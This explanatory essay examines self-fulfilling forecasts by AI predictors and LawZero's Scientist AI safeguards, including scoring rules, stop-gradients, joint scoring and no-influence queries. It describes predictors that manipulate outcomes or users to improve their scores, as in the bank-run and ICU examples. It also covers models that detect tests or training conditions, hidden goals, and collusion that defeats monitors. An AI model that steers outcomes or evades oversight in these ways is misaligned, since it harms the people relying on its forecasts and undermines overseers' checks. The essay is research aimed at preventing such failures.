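A forecaster can take account of its influence on the bank without any of this machinery. It needs only the curve f, which has two numbers in it, and perhaps the fact that the regulator publishes its figures on Mondays. It doesn't need to know how its own circuits arrive at a figure, because the figure enters the calculation as an unknown, q. Limits on self-simulation are therefore no reason to think that a system will be ignorant of its effects. Similarly, a finance minister can know what happens to the currency when she speaks without knowing how her brain works.

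In the comments on Maxwell's first post, Demski added that a predictor may learn to predict its own answers well, though imperfectly. But if it assigns probability 1 to announcing 0.4, it assigns probability zero to announcing 0.9, and calculating the probability of failure *given* an announcement of 0.9 would mean dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant use this as one example of how hard it is for a system that can predict its own behaviour to reason about doing something else. A system can avoid the division by zero by calculating what would happen if somebody set the announced figure to 0.9.

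### What trained models know about themselves

Whether training produces self-knowledge is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from language models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model processed a chosen sentence, they disturbed its activations, the numbers that pass through the network, with either dropout or Gaussian noise. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each.

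The researchers then showed each model two sentences and asked which one they had disturbed. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right about 80 percent of the time or more, and most were always right. To check that the disturbance was not just drawing the models towards one sentence, the researchers also asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of strengths at which it could find the disturbed sentence and still answer at least 95 percent of the easy questions correctly.

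The models also did fairly well when given only one sentence, with nothing to compare it with. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the top of the usable range, most reported dropout at least 66 percent of the time and noise at least 95.9 percent. Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, got better at it as each kind of disturbance grew stronger. One of them almost always answered "dropout" when choosing between "dropout" and "noise", but it recognised noise 86.7 percent of the time when the researchers renamed the options "masking" and "jitter".

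Fornasiere and colleagues care about this because developers who use dropout generally use it only in training, so a model that could detect dropout might be able to distinguish training from real use, whatever the prompt said. The experiment shows that models can answer questions about such disturbances, but it doesn't show that any model behaves differently because of them. As far as their technical reports show, none of these models was exposed to either disturbance in training.

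In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept instead of random noise into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at an earlier point in its context, then asked whether it could detect anything. By default, the model reported the insertion 0.3 percent of the time. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it did so 39.9 percent of the time, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. A test that relied on the default answers would have missed nearly all of this ability.

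The evidence that models have special access to facts about themselves is weaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it had information the records lacked. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that models guessed their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, no better than they guessed other models'.

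A model may also report on itself accurately by recalling a stored fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a study that used fine-tuning to give models random preferences, then asked them how much weight they put on each feature of a choice. After the models had some training in accurate self-report, their reported and actual weights had a correlation of about 0.75 in new domains. The models may have been observing their own decisions, or they may have recalled a description of themselves stored during fine-tuning. The distinction matters a good deal for studying introspection but much less for the bank, where a stored fact such as "this machine's figures make depositors nervous" is enough to get from 0.4 to 2/3.

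Models can also often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from 13 benchmarks alongside real ones. It measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored above 0.75. An earlier study of 1,000 transcripts found scores of up to 0.83, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed AI agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internals of each of six models. For a forecaster, the equivalent would be telling whether anyone will read its answer. Because the counterfactual oracle's answers are erased at random, the question contains no such clue.

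Developers train a language model to continue text in other people's voices, and usually then to answer as an assistant that calls itself "I". A Predictor instead learns to give probabilities for statements, so talk of an inner self should carry over poorly. But some of the findings do not depend on the assistant training. Fornasiere and colleagues checked successive versions of one model, Olmo, and found that it could locate disturbances at better than chance after learning only to predict text.

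A Predictor could also learn about itself from its data, which would presumably include articles about LawZero, papers on the Scientist AI and, after release, news reports about its forecasts. Unless somebody removes all of these, its world model seems very unlikely to leave the forecaster out. Experiments on chatbots cannot really show how readily a Predictor would work out that these documents describe it.

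### Hypotheses about itself

Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2025 design that a Scientist AI would have no situational awareness and no persistent goals. Critics on AI safety forums replied that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, since the system is part of what it has to explain. One added that errors in its model of the world could then have the same effect as persistent goals, even if the system had no hidden aims and never made an inaccurate prediction.

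Bunthut's metal box shows how that could happen. The system's mistaken theory about a machine determines which forecast it gives, and the forecast comes true. An outside observer would see a system that reliably steers towards paperclips. The critics are right about this, and it is not an adequate reply to say that the system only predicts.

A better reply, made by one defender of the design in the same discussions, is that an agent is dangerous because its outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, so they change to get around whatever people do in response. An oracle's answers instead follow a standard of truth that does not depend on what people will do with them. However, the defender explicitly excluded self-fulfilling predictions from this argument, and in those cases the standard of truth alone does not determine the answer.

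The 2026 design handles the metal box more directly. The scaffold supplies the figure in each question, so the Predictor's theory about which figure the machine tends to publish should not affect the calculation. Bengio and colleagues also make the Predictor stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one question to the next. This makes a plan that spans many questions harder to sustain.

Bengio and colleagues also rely on written explanations. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on an answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. If a hypothesis about the system itself were affecting a forecast and could be put into words, it should appear among these statements, where an auditor could read it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might also encode beliefs that cannot be put into words, which the Explainer could miss.

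## 2023–2024: What accuracy scores reward when the answer affects the outcome

The counterfactual oracle learns only from forecasts that nobody read. Scoring published forecasts can reward one that is both inaccurate and harmful, although it would be much simpler to publish and score them all.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, the kind of score that the counterfactual oracle used. It is also strictly proper, because any report other than the forecaster's real belief does worse on average. Suppose a bank fails with probability p and the system announces q. The expected squared error is

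p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² measures inaccuracy, and p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is, even for someone who knows p. The second term is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. If the announcement has no effect on p, the system can lower its error only by reducing inaccuracy, so the best answer is q = p. If the announcement affects p, the system can also lower its error by making the event more predictable.

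For the original bank, p is f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q, and the expected error becomes

0.4 − 0.4q + 0.2q²

| Announcement | True chance of failure | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

Announcing that the bank will certainly fail gives the lowest error. That forecast is 20 percentage points too high, since only about 80 of every hundred such banks fail. But the run it causes makes failure so much more predictable that it scores better than the consistent answer, 2/3. A training process that found the lowest error would teach the system to announce certain failure, even if nothing in training rewarded bank failures. As a result, 40 more banks per hundred would fail than if the system had announced nothing.

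These figures assume that depositors keep believing the forecasts. They might well stop after 20 banks survive forecasts of certain failure, and the curve would then flatten. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train large language models, has a milder version of the same problem. Under this score, the best forecast for the bank is about 0.82, which produces a true chance of failure of 0.73.

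### Why a better score is hard to find

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave a more general analysis in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They study an expert, human or machine, who knows how each possible report would change the probabilities and picks the report with the best expected score. They call a report honest if it is consistent, meaning that it matches what the expert believes once the report is out.

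They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with exactly one consistent prediction where some other announcement scores higher. Their proof starts with a case where whatever probability is announced becomes the true one. Every announcement is then accurate, and the highest scores go to those that make the event most predictable. A very slight change to how the event's probability depends on the announcement can leave only one consistent prediction. The scores hardly change, so another announcement can still score higher.

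Under squared error, a predictor can nearly always lower its expected error by moving its report slightly away from a consistent answer. Near that answer, inaccuracy grows with the square of any change in the announcement, while unpredictability changes roughly in proportion to it. Raising the bank forecast from 2/3 to 0.68, for example, adds about 0.00006 to inaccuracy and reduces unpredictability by about 0.0018. The exceptions are when the consistent answer is exactly one half or the curve is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the curve is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is a consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

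They also worked out how large the error can get. For a yes-or-no question under squared error, the best-scoring report can differ from the true probability by at most half the steepest slope of the curve. If that slope, s, is below one, the report can be at most s/(2(1 − s)) away from the consistent answer. The bank's slope is 0.4, so the limits are 0.2 and 1/3. Announcing 1 reaches both limits, so the bank is a worst case for its slope.

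In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line curves, errors could reach these limits for slopes up to one half. Steeper curves gave smaller errors, partly because no announcement can go above 1 or below 0. The researchers also generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and got results for 948. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the consistent prediction, measured as straight-line distance across all five outcomes. Its distance from the true probabilities was above about 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. The theoretical limits were much looser here. The distance from the true probabilities depended somewhat more on how far the consistent prediction was from even odds than on how strongly reports influenced the outcome.

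For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on how steeply the outcome's probability changes with the forecast. However, such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. Keeping the bank forecast within one percentage point of the truth with the kind of exponential rule Oesterheld and colleagues use would mean penalizing a small error near 2/3 nearly 800 times as heavily as the same error near one half. A network trained on such a score would probably learn very little about banks with even odds of failure. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this guarantee is similarly uneven, and that no rule can offer the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. A regulator who wanted separate probabilities for failure, takeover and survival therefore could not rely on any proper scoring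 rule to keep the error arbitrarily small.

### Holding the outcome constant

All of this assumes a search for the best-scoring answer, which most training doesn't do. Gradient descent computes which small change to the forecast would reduce the error, and the result depends on whether that calculation treats the outcome as fixed or as changing with the forecast.

When the outcome's response to the forecast is included, the slope of the bank's expected error at q = 2/3 is −0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about −0.13. Because the slope is negative, learning keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 1. A stop-gradient removes this effect by treating the chance of failure as a constant during each update. The slope is then 2(q − p), with p fixed at its current value. At a forecast of 0.4, the true chance is 0.56 and the slope is −0.32, so the forecast rises. With a step size of one half, the forecast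 follows the same path as the announcements of a regulator who corrects each one in turn. At 2/3, the slope is zero and learning stops.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that ordinary training on real outcomes already behaves like this on average. After the bank fails or survives, the outcome is recorded as 1 or 0. The algorithm calculates how much better a slightly different forecast would have scored on that same outcome, without accounting for the possibility that a different forecast would have changed it. So although steering the outcome can improve a published forecast's score, plain gradient descent on those scores leads to the consistent answer. The 2026 Scientist AI design also uses a stop-gradient in its training.

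The device makes forecasts accurate but not harmless, since publishing 2/3 still causes more failures than publishing nothing. It also works only if a consistent answer exists. When the absolute value of the curve's slope is below one everywhere, as with the original bank, repeated correction leads to the single consistent answer from any starting point. When it is below one only near a consistent answer, the forecast has to start close enough to that answer. The bank that the central bank rescues has no consistent answer, so its forecast would keep moving back and forth across one half.

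When several answers are consistent, the starting forecast can decide which one training reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run, where the chance of a run depends on the published forecast. On their example curve, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all consistent. Under small stop-gradient steps, a forecast that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Minimizing squared error on the same curve would instead lead the AI to announce that a run is certain, which would make a run about 95 percent likely.

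Treutlein and Hudson consider the stop-gradient safer because the system does not optimise the choice between outcomes, which depends on the starting point and details of the procedure. That seems right but incomplete. In the newspaper example, whether training happens to start at 0.55 or 0.65 determines whether 10 or 90 banks in a hundred suffer a run, and a developer who first trains the network on records from a panic has in effect made the choice. Treutlein and Hudson accept that even this kind of oracle could do harm, and think the safest one would answer only questions about things it cannot influence.

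### How steering gets back in

Other ways of using the same scores do reward steering. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, try various answers and make those that score well more likely. For the bank, announcements close to 1 have the best average score, so training moves towards them. A system that learns a table of average scores and picks the best entry also ends up announcing values close to 1. Choosing predictors by their published record would put the stop-gradient at a disadvantage, as it would have the counterfactual oracle. Treutlein and Hudson note that developers who compare learning methods by total error would favour those without a stop-gradient.

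The advantage is small, 0.200 against 0.222, and individual outcomes are noisy, so a regulator comparing two systems would need about 1,500 forecasts from each to detect it reliably. Needing that many forecasts might protect a small agency choosing between two vendors, but it would hardly slow a large training run.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds two ways a model could come to exploit its influence on outcomes, neither of which depends on the developers' choice of algorithm. A model may learn to search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on old records, where its answers could change nothing, may also begin to exploit its influence once people act on its answers. A stop-gradient in the training code would not prevent either, because both concern how the trained model answers new questions.

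Most experiments that train language models as forecasters were not designed to test whether accuracy scores reward influencing the outcome. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that produced several lines of reasoning and forecasts for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using only information from before a cutoff date, and then learned from the actual results. Its forecasts improved, but the markets had already settled, so the training could not have rewarded the model for influencing outcomes. Using the same method on live questions and publishing the forecasts would be a much more informative test.

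Spreading influence over many forecasters weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader separately. A trader with a small weight can hardly move the outcome, so it does best by being accurate. If the bank forecast were the average of two equally weighted traders' forecasts under squared error, each would do best to report 0.75. With a hundred such traders, the best report would be about 0.668. A trader with a large weight could still distort the published average.

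### Asking about each possible response

A forecast affects the bank through what people do about it, so the regulator can instead ask for the chance of failure under each thing they might do. No single announced probability is correct for the bank that the central bank rescues, but "0.2 with a rescue and 0.8 without" stays correct whatever anyone publishes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proved that if all we know is which things affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition captures every route from the forecast to the outcome and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Heavy withdrawals, for instance, might be a poor condition if depositors withdraw because they have heard about fraud, which can also cause the bank to fail.

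Conditional answers give a predictor a new way to steer outcomes, because the user chooses a response after reading them. Hudson illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast matches the risk that results from it, and the one with the lowest expected error is exactly 70 percent, which leaves the patient without extra care.

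Suppose the hospital instead asks for both figures and picks the better option. An honest predictor reports 90 percent without care and 20 percent with it, so the patient gets the care and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A predictor that reports 90 percent without care and 95 percent with it leads the hospital to withhold care, and its expected error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because no patient gets the care, the hospital never finds out that the 95 percent figure is false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor and a user who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

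Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two predictors, A and B, and squared error, A's expected score is

(q_B − p)² − (q_A − p)²

The unpredictability p(1 − p) was the part of the error that rewarded steering. It is the same for both predictors, so it cancels, and A gains no advantage over B by making the world easier to predict.

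In the simplest version, the hospital judges each option by the most favourable forecast it has received. If predictor A reports a 95 percent chance of death with care and predictor B reports 20 percent, the hospital relies on B and treats the patient, and A's expected error is about 0.56 higher than B's. If both report 95 percent, the patient goes untreated and they tie at zero, but either could win by switching to the honest 20 percent. Hudson proved that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, every stable combination of answers leads the user to the best option. The predictors are also honest about the option the user takes, though they may be somewhat inaccurate about the others. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum comparison gives the guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

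Hudson's longer account, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, also covers the plain question of whether the bank will fail. One predictor, chosen in advance, publishes its forecast, and its rivals see it before submitting theirs in secret. If the first announces 1, the chance of failure becomes 0.8, a rival answers 0.8, and the first loses by 0.04. A rival can beat any first forecast except 2/3. When several answers are consistent with their own effects, the scoring doesn't favour any of them. Hudson calls this a second-best solution because it doesn't steer the predictors towards the answer that is best for the user, and the answer they give could still be disastrous.

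### What the competition needs

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and a randomly generated neural network that set the true probabilities. A simulated user usually chose the action whose predicted results it liked best. Hudson deliberately let the learning algorithm follow each prediction's effect on the user's choice, which is the opposite of a stop-gradient. Without a safeguard, the model became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because it influenced the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept rising.

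In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and compared three treatments: removing the gradient through the user's choice, scoring the model against an identical copy, and scoring it against a slightly different version of itself made with dropout. The identical copy had nearly the same effect as removing the gradient, as expected, because the two treatments produce nearly identical training updates. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than removing the gradient did. It also did better than the identical copy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

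The proofs require predictors with the same beliefs. If a rival has no information and always answers 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens to the bank. Subtracting that constant doesn't change the other predictor's incentives, so it again does best by announcing 1. Two copies of one model would share their beliefs, but each would have to treat the other's answer as fixed. If each copy assumed that the other would match whatever answer it gave, it would always expect a tie, and the competition would give it no incentive to be accurate. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* lists this as an open problem and expresses doubt that any scoring rule can make predictors with private information honest.

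Boeken and colleagues remove the unpredictability term without a rival. They score a forecast on an estimate of the gap between the announced probabilities and the probabilities that the announcement produces. For the bank, one way to estimate this gap is to use two similar banks that receive the same announcement q and whose fates are independent. If y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a bank that fails and 0 for one that survives, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) has an average of (q − f(q))², which is smallest at q = 2/3. But many of the questions people most want to ask are about events that happen only once, so there is no second outcome to use. The two banks' fates would also not be independent during a financial crisis.

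Hudson assumes that a predictor may be an agent trying to maximise its accuracy, and looks for a score that makes such an agent safe. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* also considers a system with beliefs but no goals, which is what the Scientist AI is an attempt to build. Such a system would not try to raise its score. Hudson accepts the idea in principle but says that nobody knows whether such a system is possible or how to make one, since any process that selects for good behaviour can also select agents that imitate it.

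## February 2025: The first Scientist AI design and its no-influence queries

Bengio and colleagues published the first Scientist AI design in February 2025. They acknowledged that even a machine that only answers questions could count as an agent acting through its users, and that it might in effect choose among self-fulfilling predictions. Their paper proposes several safeguards, each for a different part of the problem, and argues for them without equations.

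### A fixed dataset and a single answer

A system trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for the results of its actions, so it can raise its reward by changing the world. A Scientist AI in training can change only its own parameters. It learns from a static dataset and a fixed prior, with no outside feedback, so it gains nothing during training by influencing events.

Like a Scientist AI, an agent trained inside a simulator doesn't act on the real world, yet it might still learn to tamper with its rewards. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI considers many hypotheses instead of learning one policy that maximises reward, carries nothing over between questions, and answers all kinds of questions, not only those about how to reach a goal. They concede that some of the danger returns if users ask it for plans. For example, if a user asks what steps a regulator likely took to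 end the year with no recorded bank failures, it might describe a regulator who stopped recording them.

A static dataset removes the reward for steering, but a system could still steer if several answers were equally good given the data. The design therefore requires every question to have one correct probability, determined by the prior and the data. The training objective reaches its best value only when the system gives that probability.

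This uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct once announced. For the bank where 0.1 and 0.9 are each correct if announced, Bayes' rule gives a single probability of failure, but that probability depends on what the system expects the regulator to publish. If it expects 0.1 with probability 0.75 and 0.9 with probability 0.25, it answers 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. That is the right probability for someone who doesn't yet know what the regulator will announce. But if the regulator then publishes 0.3, depositors ignore it and the true chance of failure is 0.1.

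Limited computing power also leaves some freedom. Bengio and colleagues compare training to a nearly blind explorer with only an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world. Each mountain is a group of good theories, and the explorer can miss one entirely. A critic replying to their forum post thought a very capable system might choose, without anyone noticing, among several world models that all fit the data and each give a consistent set of answers. Exact averaging would prevent this by giving every model its proper weight, but an approximation might not. The proposed remedies are to include all existing human theories among the hypotheses and to estimate how far off the network's answers could be, so that users can leave a margin for error.

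### Supposing that the answer has no influence

The design addresses self-fulfilling predictions directly by changing the question. Users ask how likely an event is, assuming that the system's answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it at once or an action agreed in advance counteracts it. Which of these the question specifies can change the answer. For the bank with two correct announcements, the answer is presumably 0.1, since depositors who hear nothing have no reason to panic, and the system no longer has to choose between two self-fulfilling figures.

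Bengio and colleagues took the idea partly from the counterfactual oracle. That scheme actually erases some answers, while in their design the deletion only has to be hypothetical. They also cite *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which recommends asking a model about a world where nobody ever sees its predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as significant progress but not a complete solution, because a model that optimizes for more than the current question could still have an incentive to manipulate the world, for example to change how often people ask it for predictions.

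### No memory, and no mention of the machine

A hidden agent would need somewhere to store its goals and its picture of its own situation, so the design gives the system no memory between questions. Each question goes to a fresh instance, any internal state used to read a long question is reset before the next one, and the same question always gets the same answer. The system therefore cannot remember that it answered 0.9 last week and then check whether the run began.

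A question can supply information that the system does not keep in memory. Suppose a regulator writes, "Last week you gave the first bank a 0.4 chance of failure, and it failed. What about the second?" This gives the system the information that it makes forecasts, that somebody reads them, and how the last one turned out. A user who adds each answer and its results to the next question recreates the missing memory, and Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent this way.

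Their safeguard is to ask questions that don't mention the AI. The regulator would describe only the second bank's accounts. This can make the answer less accurate, because if last week's forecast made depositors nervous about the second bank, the forecast is relevant and the description omits it. When a question has to mention the AI, whoever asks it can stipulate that the AI is cut off from its surroundings.

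Choosing experiments needs a further precaution. A Scientist AI would favour experiments that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. If it assigns a probability of 0.75 to bad loans and 0.25 to concealed fraud, its uncertainty about the original bank is roughly 0.81 bits. An audit that always exposes fraud would remove all of that uncertainty, while a call to a chairman who always says the bank is solvent would remove none. To learn to estimate these reductions, the system repeatedly samples a possible experiment, then a theory, then the result that the theory predicts.

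A system that looks for information gain might also find experiments that tamper with its own code or with the source of its measurements. The design excludes such experiments from consideration and treats the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world, so no plan in that world can work by altering the machine. Experiments could still affect the real machine. For example, one that blacked out a city could shut it down, and a model that places the machine outside the world would not predict that.

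In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described experiment design as three or four well-defined estimation and sampling problems, none of which needs an agent. He accepted that combining them produces something agentic, and relied on a guardrail to reject experiments that would harm people.

### Zero divided by zero

No-influence questions have a technical difficulty, which comes from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that the bank fails, given a premise and the data, is a ratio:

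P(failure | premise, data) = P(failure, premise and data) / P(premise and data)

If the data rule out the premise, the ratio's denominator is zero. The numerator is also zero, because failure cannot occur together with an impossible premise.

Suppose the system answered 0.4 in March and the regulator published the figure. A later version learns from a dataset that includes the March answer as an established fact. The regulator now asks how likely the bank was to fail that month, supposing that the system never answered. No possible history contains both the recorded answer and its absence. The correct probability q has to satisfy

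q × P(premise and data) = P(failure, premise and data)

which here becomes q × 0 = 0. That is true of 0.4, and equally true of 0.1 and 0.9. Logicians know a similar result as the principle of explosion, by which anything follows from a contradiction.

The network still returns a number. Since training penalises none of the possible answers, the number may depend on accidents such as the network's starting parameters. Bengio and colleagues worry that it could also depend on a hidden goal, which could determine the answer without reducing accuracy. If the question is about the failure of a bank that is still open and the network happens to answer 0.9, publishing that answer could cause the bank to fail.

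A supposition about the future need not cause this problem. Before publishing anything, the regulator asks how likely the bank is to fail if somebody deletes the coming answer unread. The dataset ends before the answer exists, so it cannot rule out the deletion. If the system assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a deletion and 0.4 in 10,000 to a deletion followed by a bank failure, the only correct answer is the second divided by the first, or 0.4.

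A historian asked about March would imagine the month replayed without the announcement. A conditional probability can't express that, because it keeps the whole record and adds the premise to it. The result can be odd even when the record doesn't strictly rule out the premise. A Scientist AI separates what people said from what is true, so its data might contain only newspaper reports of the March answer. If the system never answered, those reports were false. Suppose there would then be a 0.25 chance that the newspapers made an honest mistake and a 0.75 chance that speculators planted the story. Depositors read the reports either way, so the bank's chance of failure is 0.56 after a mistake and perhaps 0.8 if speculators are attacking the bank in other ways too. The system would answer 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.74, but the regulator wanted 0.4.

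Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking about a world in which the Scientist AI does not exist. That premise would have the same problem once the data included articles about the system. The premise that one future answer gets deleted conflicts with much less of the data.

### Refusing questions and checking answers

The first remedy is to reject a question whose premise is impossible. The guardrail can also reject very improbable premises, especially if harm could result, or pass them to a human. One reason is that small errors can change the answer a lot when the premise is so improbable. In the deletion example, an error of 0.00003 in the ratio's numerator would move the answer from 0.4 to 0.1 or 0.7. Another reason is that a highly capable AI with conflicting instructions, such as an urgent request and a general safety rule, might look for a far-fetched interpretation that would let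 it avoid the rule.

This remedy can rule out the no-influence question. People consult a forecaster to read its answers, so a well-informed system should assign a low probability to an answer going unread. A guardrail that rejected every premise with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would reject the deletion question above. The regulator could avoid this by actually deleting 1 percent of answers at random, but that would bring back part of the counterfactual oracle's drawback.

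The other remedy is a second instance of the Scientist AI, which checks whether revealing the first one's answer would do harm or break an ethical rule, but doesn't change the answer. For the original bank, the first instance gives a 0.4 chance of failure, assuming nobody reads the answer. The second estimates that publishing this figure would raise the chance to 0.56, and the system withholds it if 16 extra failures per hundred such banks is too many. For the bank that the central bank would rescue, the first instance gives 0.8, and the second estimates that publishing it would lower the chance of failure to 0.2, so the system can release that answer. A ban on influential forecasts would be less sensible because it would block the second forecast too.

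To do so, however, the second instance has to predict how real people will react to a real announcement, which the no-influence question let the first instance avoid. The design therefore still needs an accurate model of the system's influence. The two instances are also copies of one network, so if a flaw in training makes the first underestimate the harm from bank runs, the second will too, and it is likely to approve what it should stop. The forum critic also argued that no-influence questions basically stop working if AI systems collude.

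### A true answer to somebody else's question

A no-influence answer can pass every check and still mislead the person who asked. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who has read the answer knows the no-influence supposition is false, and knew when asking that it would be. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

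Bengio and colleagues use elections as an example of events that a forecast could influence. Suppose a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning if nobody sees the forecast. That figure assumes that volunteers will spend the last week knocking on doors. The campaign reads the forecast in private and sends the volunteers home to save money, and the chance falls to 0.6. The forecast was accurate for the question asked, which assumed that nobody would see the forecast and so excluded the campaign's reaction to it.

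Heitzig's objection is strongest when readers take the figure as a forecast of what will happen now, and much weaker when they want a warning, as the central bank does. A clear label on the answer would help, though a newspaper may well print the figure without it.

### Whether the system respects the supposition

Including a supposition in a question doesn't ensure that the system reasons from it. Even when told to "suppose nobody reads this", a badly trained network could return 0.9 because of the effect that publishing that answer will have. A network without this tendency may still use information that the supposition should exclude.

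Language models have had trouble both accepting a false premise and ignoring a known fact, and this task requires both. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models including GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise about cause and effect, then asked a yes-or-no question that depended on it. For example, they told the models that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The models were right at least 90 percent of the time when the premise agreed with what they already knew. When it added something new, the models without extra training scored between 60 and 75 percent. When it contradicted their knowledge, they did little better than guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its score on new information to about 90 percent but barely helped with contradictions. A premise about a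 future deletion is closer to new information, while one that denies the March answer is closer to a contradiction.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine language models to forecast events using only what people knew before January 2023. The models had probably learned the outcomes of about 200 of the questions in training, and could not have learned those of the other 276 or so. If the instruction had worked, they would have forecast both groups about equally well, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap in accuracy. It closed 91 percent for business questions and 33 percent for politics, perhaps because models see so much about elections. Difficulty alone does not explain the worse forecasts on later questions. On questions from the end of 2024, a DeepSeek model whose training covered the period had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for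 GPT-5.1, whose training did not. A similar leak in a bank forecaster would move its no-influence answer from 0.4 towards 2/3.

The models' written reasoning rarely showed the leak. For models trained specifically to reason, 98.8 percent of explanations contained no forbidden information, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). An auditor who relied on a Scientist AI's explanations to check that it had respected a supposition could be misled in the same way.

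These results apply most directly to the 2025 paper's short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. The long-term plan is to train a new network from scratch to estimate conditional probabilities. Handling suppositions would be part of that network's basic task, so it might do considerably better. Actually deleting some answers, as in the counterfactual oracle scheme, would test whether the system follows the supposition. If no answers are ever deleted, no outcome can show whether it did.

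## 2026: Treating the release of an answer as an intervention

The answer to a no-influence question is accurate for a world in which nobody hears it. LawZero's researchers have since changed the question. In training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the system only how likely the event would be if its answer were q, allowing that its actual answer might differ, and they would repeat this for many values of q. For the original bank, the correct replies are points on the curve f. None of them is a forecast of what the system will announce, and the figure to publish can be chosen once the curve is known.

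The idea comes from the counterfactual oracle, which used a single hypothetical case, where its answer is erased. The new version uses one case for each figure the system could announce. It is meant to avoid both the errors caused by ignoring an answer's influence and the incentive that accounting for that influence may create. The system must predict what each announcement would do, but each question fixes the announcement in advance, so the system has no announcement to choose when it answers.

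### Putting the answer into the model

Bengio and colleagues formalize this with a model of the world made of true-or-false variables, one for each statement, such as "the bank fails this month". Released answers must also be variables, because depositors react to them. Since each answer is a probability, the researchers write it in binary and give each digit its own statement, such as "the first binary digit of the released answer about the bank is 1".

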